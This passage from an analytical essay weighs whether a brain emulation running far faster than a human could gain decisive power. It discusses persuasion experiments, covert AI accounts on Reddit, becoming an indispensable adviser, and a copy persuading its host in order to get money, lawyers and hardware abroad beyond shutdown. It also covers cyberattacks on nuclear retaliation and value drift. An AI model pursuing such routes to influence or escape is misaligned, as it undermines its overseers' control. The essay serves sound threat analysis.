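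Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. (These figures aren't directly comparable with the shifts in the table, which are on a scale of 0 to 100.) A faster chatbot would have had the same difficulty, since speed would not have made people bring up economic policy more often.

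The effects of a conversation also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A persuader who wants lasting influence has to keep talking to people, which a fast mind could easily do if they kept agreeing to talk.

Changing what people do may be harder than changing what they say. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Linch objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) that people may decide differently about larger sums. That seems right, and it applies even more to choices such as handing over a company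 or disobeying an order.

People also resist persuasion when they know the persuader's aim. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants saw the chatbot's aim and exact instructions before the conversation. The warning made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested. An emulation that everyone knew was seeking power would meet similar resistance.

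A copied mind might try to hide its aims. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most laboratory experiments provide little evidence about manipulation, partly because testing it is unethical. Linch describes an exception, in which researchers from Zurich covertly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum. The accounts posed as various people, including a trauma counsellor, and changed more minds than about 98 per cent of the forum's users. However, people go to that forum to have their views challenged, so even this experiment had a willing audience.

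### Becoming hard to do without

The copy could gain influence without a mass audience by advising the few people whose decisions everyone else already follows. Suppose a minister has 20 minutes for each decision. At 1,000 times human speed, the copy would experience those 20 minutes as about two weeks, enough time to read the relevant laws and reports and compare the options. It would then choose what to include in a briefing of perhaps three pages, which is all the minister has time to read.

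If a copied mind wrote briefs for government ministers, people's slowness would help it gain influence. A minister who checked every brief properly would make far fewer decisions than one who trusted the copy, and might look less competent. After some years, the officials who used to write the briefs would have moved on, and the department might struggle to do the work without the copy.

A copy that thinks fast would still need time to gain a position as an adviser. Organisations usually give an adviser small tasks first, and many decisions take months or years to turn out well or badly. A copy that is right about next year's budget can't prove it until next year. Officials whose jobs are at risk also have a strong reason to delay the process.

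Human careers offer some evidence of how an advantage in thinking could become influence, though nobody has run an experiment on it. Robert Moses never won an election, yet he shaped New York's roads, bridges and parks for about four decades. He drafted laws himself, knew their details better than the legislators who passed them, and held many public posts at once. His knowledge brought him influence, but the state's governor had more formal authority and ended Moses's power in 1968 by merging his bridge agency into a larger one.

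A supplier can also become hard to avoid. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if rival campaigns all use the same persuasive AI systems, the companies that supply them could favor one side by deciding which positions the AI will argue for. With an emulation, the host would at first hold this kind of power.

### "Intelligence is not power"

A common objection to premise 4 is that intelligence is not power. Brilliant scientists mostly work for less brilliant people, and some people solve problems two or three times as fast as their colleagues without gaining much power. Political power also tends to become harder to gain the more someone has, because other people notice and resist. A mind running at ten times human speed does the work of ten people, or perhaps thirty if it never rests, and companies of that size don't take over countries.

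Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that groups have often used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate others, as the Spanish conquistadors did. Leaders also exercise power without unusual physical strength. A president or chief executive spends most of the time reading, talking and deciding, and thousands of people act on their decisions.

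But people obey a president because a constitution gives the president authority, and they obey a chief executive because the company pays them. They would ignore a clever stranger who gave the same orders. The conquering groups had ships and weapons as well as plans, while the engineer's copy begins with only the ability to think.

Differences between brilliant scientists reveal little about how much influence a mind could gain if it got nine years of thinking time in one working day, because the scientists all think at roughly the same speed, need sleep and have perhaps forty working years.

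Both sides are partly right, because extra thought is much more useful to someone who already has some control over an institution. A fast mind in charge of a large company's budget could find opportunities that the company's managers had missed and act on them before anyone else saw them, but the same mind would have almost no influence if nobody read its messages.

### Somebody else's electricity

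The copied engineer starts with no body, no property, and no legal standing unless someone grants it. Without legal standing, it can't sign a contract, open a bank account or sue anyone in its own name. British law requires every company to have at least one human director. In a 2022 case about an AI system, an American appeals court ruled that only a human being can be an inventor under patent law. A court might decide that a copied engineer counts as human, but a living person would probably have to bring the case.

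At first, the copy can't do anything in the outside world without its host. Trading profits go into the host's account, manufacturers sign contracts with the host, and the copy's messages travel over the host's network. The host can also cut the electricity. If someone takes ten seconds to walk to the switch, a copy running at 10,000 times human speed has about 28 subjective hours to think, but it can't physically stop them.

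The copy is also in a poor position to bargain. Unlike a living employee, it can't leave and take its skills to a competitor. It also gains little by refusing to work if the host has a saved version from before the dispute. The host can restart that version without mentioning the dispute, and lose only what the copy has learned since then and not written down.

The host may come to depend on the copy too. If the copy earns $5 billion a year, each day without it costs the host about $14 million, unless a saved version can take over. A host with debts or impatient investors might keep it running despite serious doubts about what it wants.

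The host also has to listen to the copy to get any use out of it, so the host is a much better target for persuasion than a voter who ignores text messages. They may talk every day, so the effect of one conversation need not fade before the next. But the host has good reason to be suspicious and can ask other people for advice. Persuading the host is probably the copy's best chance of gaining influence. If it succeeds, it might get a lawyer, control of some money, and hardware in a second country, and the original host could then no longer stop it by cutting the electricity in one building.

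## Whether the lead would be decisive

So far the copied engineer has had no competitors. In practice, a laboratory that managed to copy a person would probably have others close behind it, and governments would take an interest. Premise 5 is that none of them can match or stop the copy in time.

### The gap at the front

Bostrom's 2014 argument for a decisive lead, summarised in Katja Grace's reading-group guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014), applies to any project that might reach superintelligence. Whether a lead is decisive depends on how much more the project can do than its nearest competitor. That gap depends on how far ahead the project starts, how fast everyone is improving, and how quickly rivals copy its advances. In the technological races Bostrom looked at, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead.

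How much a head start matters depends on how fast the projects are improving. Suppose both projects double what they can do every *D* months, and the leader is *L* months ahead. The leader is then 2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup> times as capable as the other. A six-month lead makes it 7 per cent more capable if the doubling time is five years, and 64 times as capable if the doubling time is one month.

Brain emulation might bring an unusually sudden jump in capability, because a nearly finished emulation is close to useless. Hanson expected that a model with an important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would go mad or attempt suicide. One last correction could turn a broken program into a working engineer. But if the chips run that engineer at only a few times human speed, the laboratory has gained little more than the work of a few extra engineers, at great expense.

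Bostrom also thought that a project taking a route other than AI would probably have to be large, which would make it easier for governments to monitor and take over. Nobody could buy thousands of electron microscopes and 20,000 AI chips without being noticed.

### A six-month lead

Suppose the engineer's copy starts six months before any rival's. At 5 times human speed, about the most the cheapest workable machine could manage on current chips, it has 2.5 subjective years before a rival starts. At 10,000 times human speed it has 5,000, roughly as long as writing has existed.

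Much less of that time counts if the work has to wait for the outside world. The table uses Amdahl's law to show how many years of ordinary progress the copy would make in the six months on a project that one engineer could do alone.

| Share of the work that is thinking | 5 times human speed | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 99% | 2.4 years | 25 years | 50 years |
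| 90% | 1.8 years | 4.6 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 10 months | 1 year | 1 year |

If a tenth of the work is waiting that faster thinking can't shorten, 5,000 subjective years yield five years of progress, and a copy running at only 100 times human speed makes almost as much progress in the same calendar time. If half the work is waiting, even the fastest copy ends up just six months ahead of an engineer working at human speed.

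A product five years ahead of the competition could make its owner rich, but its competitors would still exist. A competitor with 50 engineers puts 25 years of work into the same six months, so one copy could easily fall behind on a job that a team can divide.

Once a rival starts its own copy at the same speed, the leader's proportional advantage shrinks over time. If the rival starts six months late and both copies run at 10,000 times human speed, then six months later the leader has had 10,000 subjective years and the rival 5,000. Five years after the rival starts, the figures are 55,000 and 50,000. If the rival instead ran its copy twice as fast on newer chips, it would catch up in six months.

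The gap can widen only if the copy uses its lead to improve faster than its rivals. It could design better chips, but someone would have to make them. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) assumes that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to set up and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. A six-month lead would be over long before either opened. Its host could use better software almost at once, for example if the copy found a way to run itself in a tenth of the memory. Software improvements therefore seem the most likely way for a short lead to become a long one.

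### Rivals who copy and rivals who attack

In a dissent included in Grace's guide, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano points out that new technologies rarely let a small group dominate, because they spread. An inventor usually earns more by selling an invention widely than by hoarding it. A small group with a better tool also does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the tool makes up for the group's smaller size.

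Christiano thinks a team with a budget of $1 billion would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity for its lead to be decisive. Even then, it would produce about $10 trillion a year, less than a tenth of the world's output. With a 1,000-fold rise, it would produce less than the world spends on its armed forces. A speedup factor of 10,000 would raise productivity by less than 10,000-fold, since it made the pump project only ten times faster.

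One reader of the guide objected that a project doesn't need to outproduce everyone if it can steal from them or defeat their armies. Christiano replied that a very productive company is more likely to have its property confiscated than to get away with large-scale theft. That seems right for the engineer's host, whose computers are in a building that some country's police can reach.

Leads in AI have faded quickly so far. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), one of the main reasons is that better methods keep reducing the computing power that followers need. A lead in emulation could also fade quickly, because a second laboratory that obtained the rules by which synapses learn would only have to scan a brain.

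Secrecy might be easier once people stop doing the research. A reader's comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that if AIs do all the sensitive work, no human knows enough to leak it and no human spy can join the team. A copied engineer in a sealed machine might keep secrets just as well. But the engineer's designs are useful only once they leave the machine, and a competitor can then buy a product made from them and take it apart.

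In the best-known technological monopoly, the United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American design that its spies had obtained. One reader of Grace's guide thought the Americans could have conquered the world in that time. Another disagreed, pointing out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might not have defeated it. Grace added that even if the United States could have done it, a small group inside the country would have found it very hard.

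Nuclear weapons now make any such conquest harder. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a lead in superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if it stopped a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate. The copy could spend 5,000 subjective years working out how to find submarines, but finding them would still require putting sensors in the sea. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that robotics is improving fast enough to produce new weapons in time. It also argues that an AI that would be decisive against today's systems may not be decisive against a rival whose AI is only slightly worse.

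*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that rapid progress could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive advantage, even over nuclear-armed states. One proposed method is a cyberattack that disables a country's ability to retaliate. A cyberattack would suit a fast mind better than building weapons, because much of the work is thinking and the attack travels over a network. But an attacker can't rehearse against the real systems without risking discovery, and would need to disable nearly all of them at once.

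Rivals may act before anyone knows whether the lead would be decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls it deeply uncertain whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, but warns that foreign governments might fear for their country's survival anyway. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), rapid progress could leave states unsure who is stronger and afraid of being overtaken. A frightened government could sabotage the host's data centre or fire missiles at it, and would have more reason to attack early the faster the host claimed its engineer could think.

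### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might avoid a war by growing richer than everyone else combined. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if machines could do all mental and physical work. An economy could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and its growth would keep accelerating.

The essay's simplest model makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size. If *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the starting size and *k* is a constant, the size at time *t* is

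*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*).

Suppose one country starts with 60 per cent of the world's output and everyone else has 40. When the leader has grown tenfold, from 60 to 600, the others have reached only 100, and the leader's share is 86 per cent. When the leader reaches 6,000, the others have about 118, and its share is 98 per cent.

The model leaves out trade. If a country with a quarter of world output stopped trading with the others while they kept trading among themselves, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. So a country or group of allies needs more than half of world output before the argument favours it. Forethought's most serious objection is that followers can copy technology instead of inventing it. To stop them, the leader would have to block many profitable sales, and Forethought doubts that a country would manage this without a very determined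 effort.

The essay also considers a single company, which is closer to the case of the engineer's host. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as machines and buildings. A company that began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. The author thought that a doubling time of about a year was more likely soon after general AI arrived, which would turn $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion in nine months. (A later note says that much faster doubling is more plausible if AI has already made itself far more capable by improving its own software.)

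The engineer's host would start with much less. If it had $5 billion, about the annual value of all the world's latency races, it would need 17 doublings to overtake everyone else. That would take 17 months at one doubling a month, or 17 years at one a year. During that time, it would be buying land, metal and electricity from the people it was overtaking.

Sytsma tests how long such leads last with a model of two competing economies. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months in technology, hardware and the use of AI. Sytsma then runs the model for 20 simulated years, thousands of times, with different assumptions about how leads grow or fade. These are the results when investment can adjust quickly:

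| Head start | Follower catches up | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start made the largest gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. This is because, in the model, the feedback between technology, hardware and income determines whether a gap grows or shrinks, while the length of the head start affects only how large the gap is when that feedback becomes dominant.

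Sytsma makes clear that the percentages are not probabilities. In 96 per cent of the runs with a hundredfold gap, better technology directly made technology improve faster. Sytsma drew the strength of that effect at random from between −0.30 and 0.50, where any positive value means that being ahead speeds up the leader's further progress. About five-eighths of the range is positive, so most runs began with an assumption that favours the leader.

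Even when a lead was self-reinforcing, it took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap. Rivals would have time to respond, but they would need to start early. A follower that waited until the leader was five times as rich and then used the strongest countermeasures in the model prevented the hundredfold gap in 12 per cent of these cases. It succeeded in 93 per cent of the cases where technology was not self-reinforcing.

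### A crowd of emulations

Hanson expects emulations to transform the economy without any one of them ruling it. In the 1994 article, the first productive emulation shows investors that making more is profitable. They lend people the money to be scanned, or lend a copy the money to buy its own hardware, and the copy repays them from its wages. Anyone who thinks a copy's life would be worth living can keep making copies until wages fall to the lowest level that some capable person will accept.

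These emulations run at many speeds. At first, great speed isn't worth its price in most jobs, because other workers and machines still run at a human pace. As emulations make up more of the economy, whole communities can speed up together. Hanson's 2016 book puts the typical emulation at about a thousand times human speed. An engineer at that speed would be ordinary, with customers, lenders and competitors who could keep up.

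Hanson doubts that emulations would seize power as a group. He compares them to short people, who could in theory kill all the tall people, but know that another group they belong to, such as blond people, might be next, and have close friends who are tall. Revolts are more common among groups that live apart or have few rights, so Hanson advises letting emulations live, work and trade among ordinary people, and warns against treating them as property.

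Power could still become very concentrated. Hanson thinks that if scanning is expensive and copying is cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job. The copies would compete with each other, but everyone else might have little chance of joining them.

Hanson also expects in his 2016 book that the emulation economy will double about once a month. At that rate, a laboratory with a six-month lead would be 64 times as large as a rival growing equally fast. He answers that the economy grows as a whole, because each firm depends on thousands of others for parts, power and customers. I think this explains why hoarding its engineer would hurt the first host, but not why the host would have to share.

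 A host that cared more about power than money might accept the cost, at least until its rivals had emulations of their own.

### Slow chips and stolen copies

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. For example, at the estimated speed of about five times human speed, a copy with a six-month lead over a rival would experience 2.5 subjective years in that time. If the scan arrived 20 years later and chips could then run a copy at 100 times human speed, the same lead would give it 50 subjective years. They also suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before scientists fully understand them would be safer, because more emulations would exist at the start.

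Whether emulation makes conflict between countries more likely depends heavily on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can protect their processors. Emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processing time is easy to steal, because a thief could gain a workforce without buying hardware.

Theft could shorten the engineer's lead or extend it. A rival that stole the engineer's file would have a trained copy without scanning anyone. The file is about 3.5 petabytes and would take about a month to send at 10 gigabits a second, so an alert host should notice. To extend the lead, the copy or its host could hack other people's computers. But thousands of hacked home computers could not run a fast brain, because messages between them take far too long. The thief would need to take over a whole data centre, and its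 owner could turn off the power.

Computer security also affects whether laboratories should publish their methods. If computers are secure, openness lets more groups build emulations and makes it harder for one group to get far ahead, but if they are insecure, openness may mainly help attackers. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour openness.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that a conqueror can win without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. His main examples are the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he had taken the Aztec capital. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200 men, captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had an army of about 40,000 nearby.

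Neither Cortés nor Pizarro won with Spanish soldiers alone. Tens of thousands of local people who resented Aztec rule fought alongside Cortés, and Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists these divisions among the causes historians give for the conquests, along with Spanish boldness, guns and horses. Smallpox also killed thousands of people in the Aztec capital before the city fell.

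In a comment on Grace's guide, Kokotajlo replies that a machine seeking power would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which was taking the machine's advice. On disease, Kokotajlo points to Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized important Indian Ocean ports for Portugal in the same period, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and no help from an epidemic. Critics answer that Albuquerque took trading ports rather than empires, and that many campaigns in history have succeeded.

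The history of conquest also includes many failures. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and the same kinds of weapons as Cortés, and only four survived. The famous conquests show that a small group with a modest lead can sometimes win, but they are little evidence of how often this happens.

The conquest of the Aztecs shows how allies can make up for small numbers, which matters for a copy with no body. An emulation advising one side in a civil war would not have to defeat anyone itself. But the Aztecs had two years to learn about horses and cannon, which was too short to breed or make their own. A modern state that lost a battle to an enemy with a fast adviser could try to get its own, or bomb the computer running the enemy's. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a few large bombs could kill all the emulations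 if they lived in a few dense cities, as Hanson imagines.

### If general AI arrives first

The original thought experiment compares a fast copy with people who have only ordinary computers. Hanson's 1994 article depends on a similar condition, that writing human-level AI turns out to be harder than copying a brain. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, while nobody had shown that an emulated worm could learn as the original did.

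Most forecasters expect AI to stay ahead of brain emulation. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. Of the 67, 89 per cent thought such systems were unlikely to arrive before general AI, defined as AI that can do almost all economically valuable work at least as well as people. The median expert gave a 15 per cent chance that the first conscious system would be a brain simulation, and a 50 per cent chance that it would come from machine learning. The survey is only indirect evidence, because an emulation could do useful work whether or not it was conscious.

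The 2026 assessment that produced the figure of 20,000 chips also forecasts that general AI will arrive first, probably within five to ten years. It suggests that even with superintelligent help, making the first human emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year. Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature, tissue needs weeks of chemical treatment, and researchers would want to test the method on a mouse before destroying a person's brain.

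The first copied engineer would probably face rivals who already had fast, copyable AI models. The chips that run one engineer at a few times human speed could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model, each writing faster than the engineer talks. A minister could have an AI check the engineer's brief within minutes, and a rival company could have its own AI agents work on a better pump.

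Faster chips would not restore the engineer's lead, because AI models would run on them too. A copy running at 10,000 times human speed would still have a six-month lead over unaided people, but the lead that mattered would be over AI models. Bostrom's argument might still apply to whichever AI project was in front, but the engineer would have arrived too late to be the front-runner.

Emulations would come first only if AI progress stalled for a long time or brain research sped up enormously. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation, with funding probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. Emulation also needs good AI to trace neurons. Experts took about 3.5 hours per neuron to correct software's tracing of one piece of human brain. At that rate, correcting a whole brain's tracing would take 300 billion hours,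 or more than 12 years of work by all 12 million of the world's researchers. The tracing AI wouldn't need to be generally intelligent, but it would have to be far more accurate than the software used for that piece.

Governments could also hold AI back while allowing brain research to continue. The 2026 assessment gives about a 1 per cent chance that countries agree on such a pause and that emulations prove useful during it. The pause would have to last until laboratories had scanned a brain, worked out how synapses learn and built the hardware. Governments that could stop every advanced AI project for that long could probably also stop a laboratory from running an emulated engineer at 10,000 times human speed.

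## What a fast copy would want, and whose wishes would prevail

Premise 6 is that the copy's own wishes decide what happens. This combines three separate claims: that a fast mind could dominate everyone else, that it would want to, and that the world would then turn out as it wished. Plenty of people have wanted to rule but lacked the ability. George Washington had at least a chance of ruling in 1783, when he led a victorious army, but he went home to his farm. Revolutionaries have often seized a country and ended up with one that none of them intended.

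Suppose a pump company asks its best engineer to be scanned, and the engineer gladly agrees. The engineer has always wanted to design a pump that poor villages can afford. The company wants one it can patent and sell at a good margin, and its competitors are about to scan their own engineers. Suppose also that the copy runs at 10,000 times human speed and is far enough ahead to get its way, though the obstacles to a decisive lead make this unlikely.

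### What the copy starts with

A faithful copy starts out wanting what the engineer wanted on the day of the scan. It loves the same children and holds the same grudges. The company has worked with this person for fifteen years and knows how they behave when tired or overruled, which is more than anyone knows about a newly built mind.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* opposes the research but calls a true emulation "aligned or mostly-aligned", meaning that its goals would roughly match human values. It objects that half-finished emulations would help AI developers build dangerous systems long before anyone finished a whole one. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon likewise describes emulations as a "relatively known quantity" compared with AI. The slide for that point showed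 soldiers marching, as a reminder that human values have drawbacks too.

Affection for particular people should also restrain the copy, since its own family would be among those it took power from. But at 10,000 times human speed, a one-minute phone call lasts about a week, so the copy would have to slow down to talk to them. During an hour's dinner at human speed, it would miss more than a year of thinking, so a copy in a race might start spending less time with its family.

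### Clever but not kind

A laboratory may find the engineer's cleverness easier to copy than the engineer's kindness, because a person's motives can change while their abilities stay the same. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease seem to have this effect on some patients, who keep their memories and skills but want different things. The drugs imitate dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal reward, among other things. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on 3,090 patients and found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in 17 per cent of those taking such drugs, against 7 per cent of the others. The study could not prove that the drugs were responsible, though doctors often see the behaviour fade when a patient stops taking them.

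The 2026 assessment with the estimate of about 20,000 chips per emulation uses similar evidence. Antidepressants alter emotional reactions, and lost sleep disrupts memory, while people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Small errors in the learning rules may therefore disturb a copy's character before its competence. According to the assessment, a scan could quite possibly produce a person who is effectively drunk or insane.

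A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* gives a reason to expect errors in a copy's motivation in particular. The commenter argues that the cortex, which does most of a person's learning and reasoning, uses much the same learning method throughout, while innate drives such as loneliness and compassion depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons elsewhere, each with its own job. Neuroscientists work out about ten of these groups in detail each year, so the whole set would take centuries at that pace. A complete scan would record the groups' wiring anyway, but researchers would have trouble telling whether the model of each one behaved correctly.

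They might fill such gaps with machine learning, adjusting the unknown parts until the copy works. The essay warns that this makes the copy more capable without making it much more human, because usefulness is easier to measure than goodness. The result could pass for the engineer for 30 seconds and grow stranger as it learned. The pump company would soon notice an error that spoiled the copy's designs, but it might take much longer to notice that the copy had stopped caring about the people who drank the water.

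### Fifty-seven seconds alone

At a million times human speed, the copy can do all the thinking for a new pump in 57 seconds. The copy experiences this as nearly 22 months, during which no human can get a message to it.

Few people have ever been cut off for so long. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow to simulate a flight to Mars. One reported symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of the weeks, and the two most stressed men accounted for most of the conflicts, but two others had no apparent trouble. The six had one another for company, whereas the French cave explorer Michel Siffre spent about six months alone in a Texas cave in 1972 and thought of suicide.

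Prisons provide longer and more disputed cases. A 2010 study followed about 250 male prisoners in Colorado for a year and found that, contrary to its hypothesis, those in solitary confinement did not deteriorate. Critics doubted that prisoners had answered the questionnaires honestly. Albert Woodfox spent more than 40 years in solitary confinement in Louisiana and afterwards wrote a lucid memoir, although he had letters, books, a legal fight and other prisoners within shouting distance.

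At 10,000 times human speed, the Moscow mission would last 75 minutes of outside time, and Woodfox's four decades would last about a day and a half. Vinge guessed that a mind running at a million times human speed would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but gave no evidence. Judging by Siffre's experience, a copy left alone at that speed might be in serious trouble within 16 seconds.

The company can prevent most of this. It can pause the copy whenever there is nothing to do, and run several copies at the same speed so that they have someone to talk to. But no one knows whether a person would stay sane for a century among their own duplicates. Loneliness is a much greater danger for a single copy that must think without a break, which is also the copy that gains most from speed.

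### Fifty years in a weekend

People change even if they stay sane. In 2018 Rodica Damian and colleagues compared personality tests that 1,795 Americans had taken in high school and again 50 years later. The average correlation between the scores was about 0.3, so the early scores accounted for only about a tenth of the differences between people in old age. A copy running at 10,000 times human speed lives 50 years in 44 hours, so it could change that much over a weekend.

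The comparison exaggerates in one respect, because teenagers change more than adults do and the engineer is an adult. Personality also isn't the same as values, and much of the change was for the better, since people tend to become calmer and more conscientious as they age. But the study covers only one weekend of the copy's life, and *value drift*, the gradual change in what a mind wants, has no known stopping point over several subjective centuries. If a person has what Sandberg calls a "change budget", a limit on how much they can change before becoming somebody else, a fast copy uses it up in very little calendar time. Restarting the copy from a saved state restores the budget but erases what it has learned since.

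The commenter thinks permanent values are too much to ask for, because every generation hands the world to its children without any guarantee of what they will do with it, and hopes that a good disposition will be enough. This seems right up to a point, but children gain power slowly, in their billions, alongside parents who can still argue with them. The copy might go through the equivalent of several generations between two board meetings, with nobody else there to object.

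### What power does to people

A copy with a decisive lead would have more power than any person has ever had. Psychologists can study only much smaller amounts of power. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had people act as leaders in games played for real money. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that shrank the group's total. They did this more often when they had more followers and more options. Leaders who had scored well on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but power affected them too.

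Other results are more encouraging. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found in 2012 that feeling powerful made people more selfish if morality mattered little to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it mattered a great deal. Some findings have failed to replicate. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that reminding people of a time when they had power made them worse at seeing another person's point of view. When researchers at about 20 universities repeated one of the experiments some years later, they found no such effect.

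None of these people had power over anyone for more than an hour or two, and only small sums of money were at stake. A copy would also differ from every dictator in history, because the people it ruled would hardly seem to move. It might stop thinking of them as people, or it might equally feel protective of them, as many people do towards the very old. The experiments give some reason to distrust a powerful copy, but they can't show how likely it is to abuse its power.

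### Whom to scan

Who is copied first matters a great deal if that copy might end up in charge. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a 2019 workshop at which the neuroscientist Randal Koene raised the possibility that a single bad actor could become a sort of god.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare choosing the first person to upload to selecting astronauts, Supreme Court justices and DNA donors. They want a volunteer between 21 and 65 who is content with life, generous, and more interested in other people's welfare than in power. They would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for violence or any of several psychiatric diagnoses, including bipolar disorder. Finalists would live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so the researchers could see how they behave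 when they aren't trying to make a good impression.

They would also bar the project's own staff and relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. The same reasoning applies to the pump company's engineer, even if the engineer is willing, because the engineer's salary depends on the people asking.

Long observation should screen out candidates who are obviously cruel. It can't show how someone would behave with great power, because none of the finalists has any, and honest people in Bendahan's games became corrupt once they had power. A candidate who badly wants to rule also has a strong incentive to be charming throughout a year of observation.

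Another of Feygin and colleagues' criteria, that the person be fairly passive and dislike conflict, could backfire. Such a copy is less likely to seize power but also less likely to refuse when its host asks for something terrible, so an unscrupulous company would choose the same person.

Their suggestion of scanning several people from different cultures at once seems better. It doesn't require anyone to identify a saint, and the copies would be less likely to all go wrong in the same way. Ideally, the people scanned would include a team of AI safety researchers. But on 2026 hardware, each extra person would need another 20,000 chips, and a company in a hurry might settle for one person.

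### A known person or a well-tested AI

The 2026 assessment questions whether a copied person would deserve more trust than an AI. Developers can already see far more inside a language model than anyone can see inside a brain, and by the time emulation arrives they will have put much more work into designing and testing their models. Ordinary people are not especially trustworthy, and even a perfect copy would live in circumstances that no person has faced.

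The best reply is that the copied engineer starts in a small and familiar part of the range of possible values. Salamon points out that values differ starkly even among animals, and that the range for designed minds seems much larger. Training could leave an AI almost anywhere in that range, so its developers need all those tests just to find out what they have built. Language models do get a start from the human writing they learn from, but a model can learn to describe kindness without becoming kind.

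The argument about visibility is also weaker than it looks. A laboratory could read all 170 trillion simulated synapses of an emulation at any moment, which no one can do with a living brain, but it wouldn't know how to tell from those readings whether the engineer is lying.

The reply seems stronger for an hour's work by an accurate copy of somebody the company knows well. As the subjective years add up, the known starting point matters less and testing matters more, which favours the AI. Watching one emulation for a thousand hours would cost about $40 million at the estimated price of $40,000 an hour, while testing an AI model for the same time would cost a tiny fraction of that. If the laboratory has filled the gaps in its brain model with machine learning, the emulation is also partly an AI that hardly anyone has tested, which makes the comparison even worse for it.

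### Ten thousand years to wait for a pump

Suppose the copy stays sane and kind, gains control of the company and orders the cheap pump for villages. A factory still needs a year to set up a production line. By the time the first pump is ready, the copy has lived another 10,000 years and may no longer care about pumps or villages.

So even a copy that always gets its way may no longer want what it gets. The pump matches what the copy wanted when it placed the order, and by the time the pump arrives the copy could be a very different person. The copy can avoid this by pausing itself until the factory is ready, but then it has to trust somebody else to run things for the year. It could run a few copies in shifts, though the ones on duty would age while the others were paused. Or it could slow down to human speed, where its wishes would last about as long as anyone's, but it would lose the advantage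 that put it in charge.

### Loyal by design

The company has its own plans for the copy and, as its host, starts with more power. When the copy argues for the cheap pump, the company can point to the contract that the engineer signed before the scan. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation must honour a contract it had no part in signing. The copy's case is stranger than an heir's because the copy remembers signing. But the engineer may have imagined at the time that somebody else would be doing the work.

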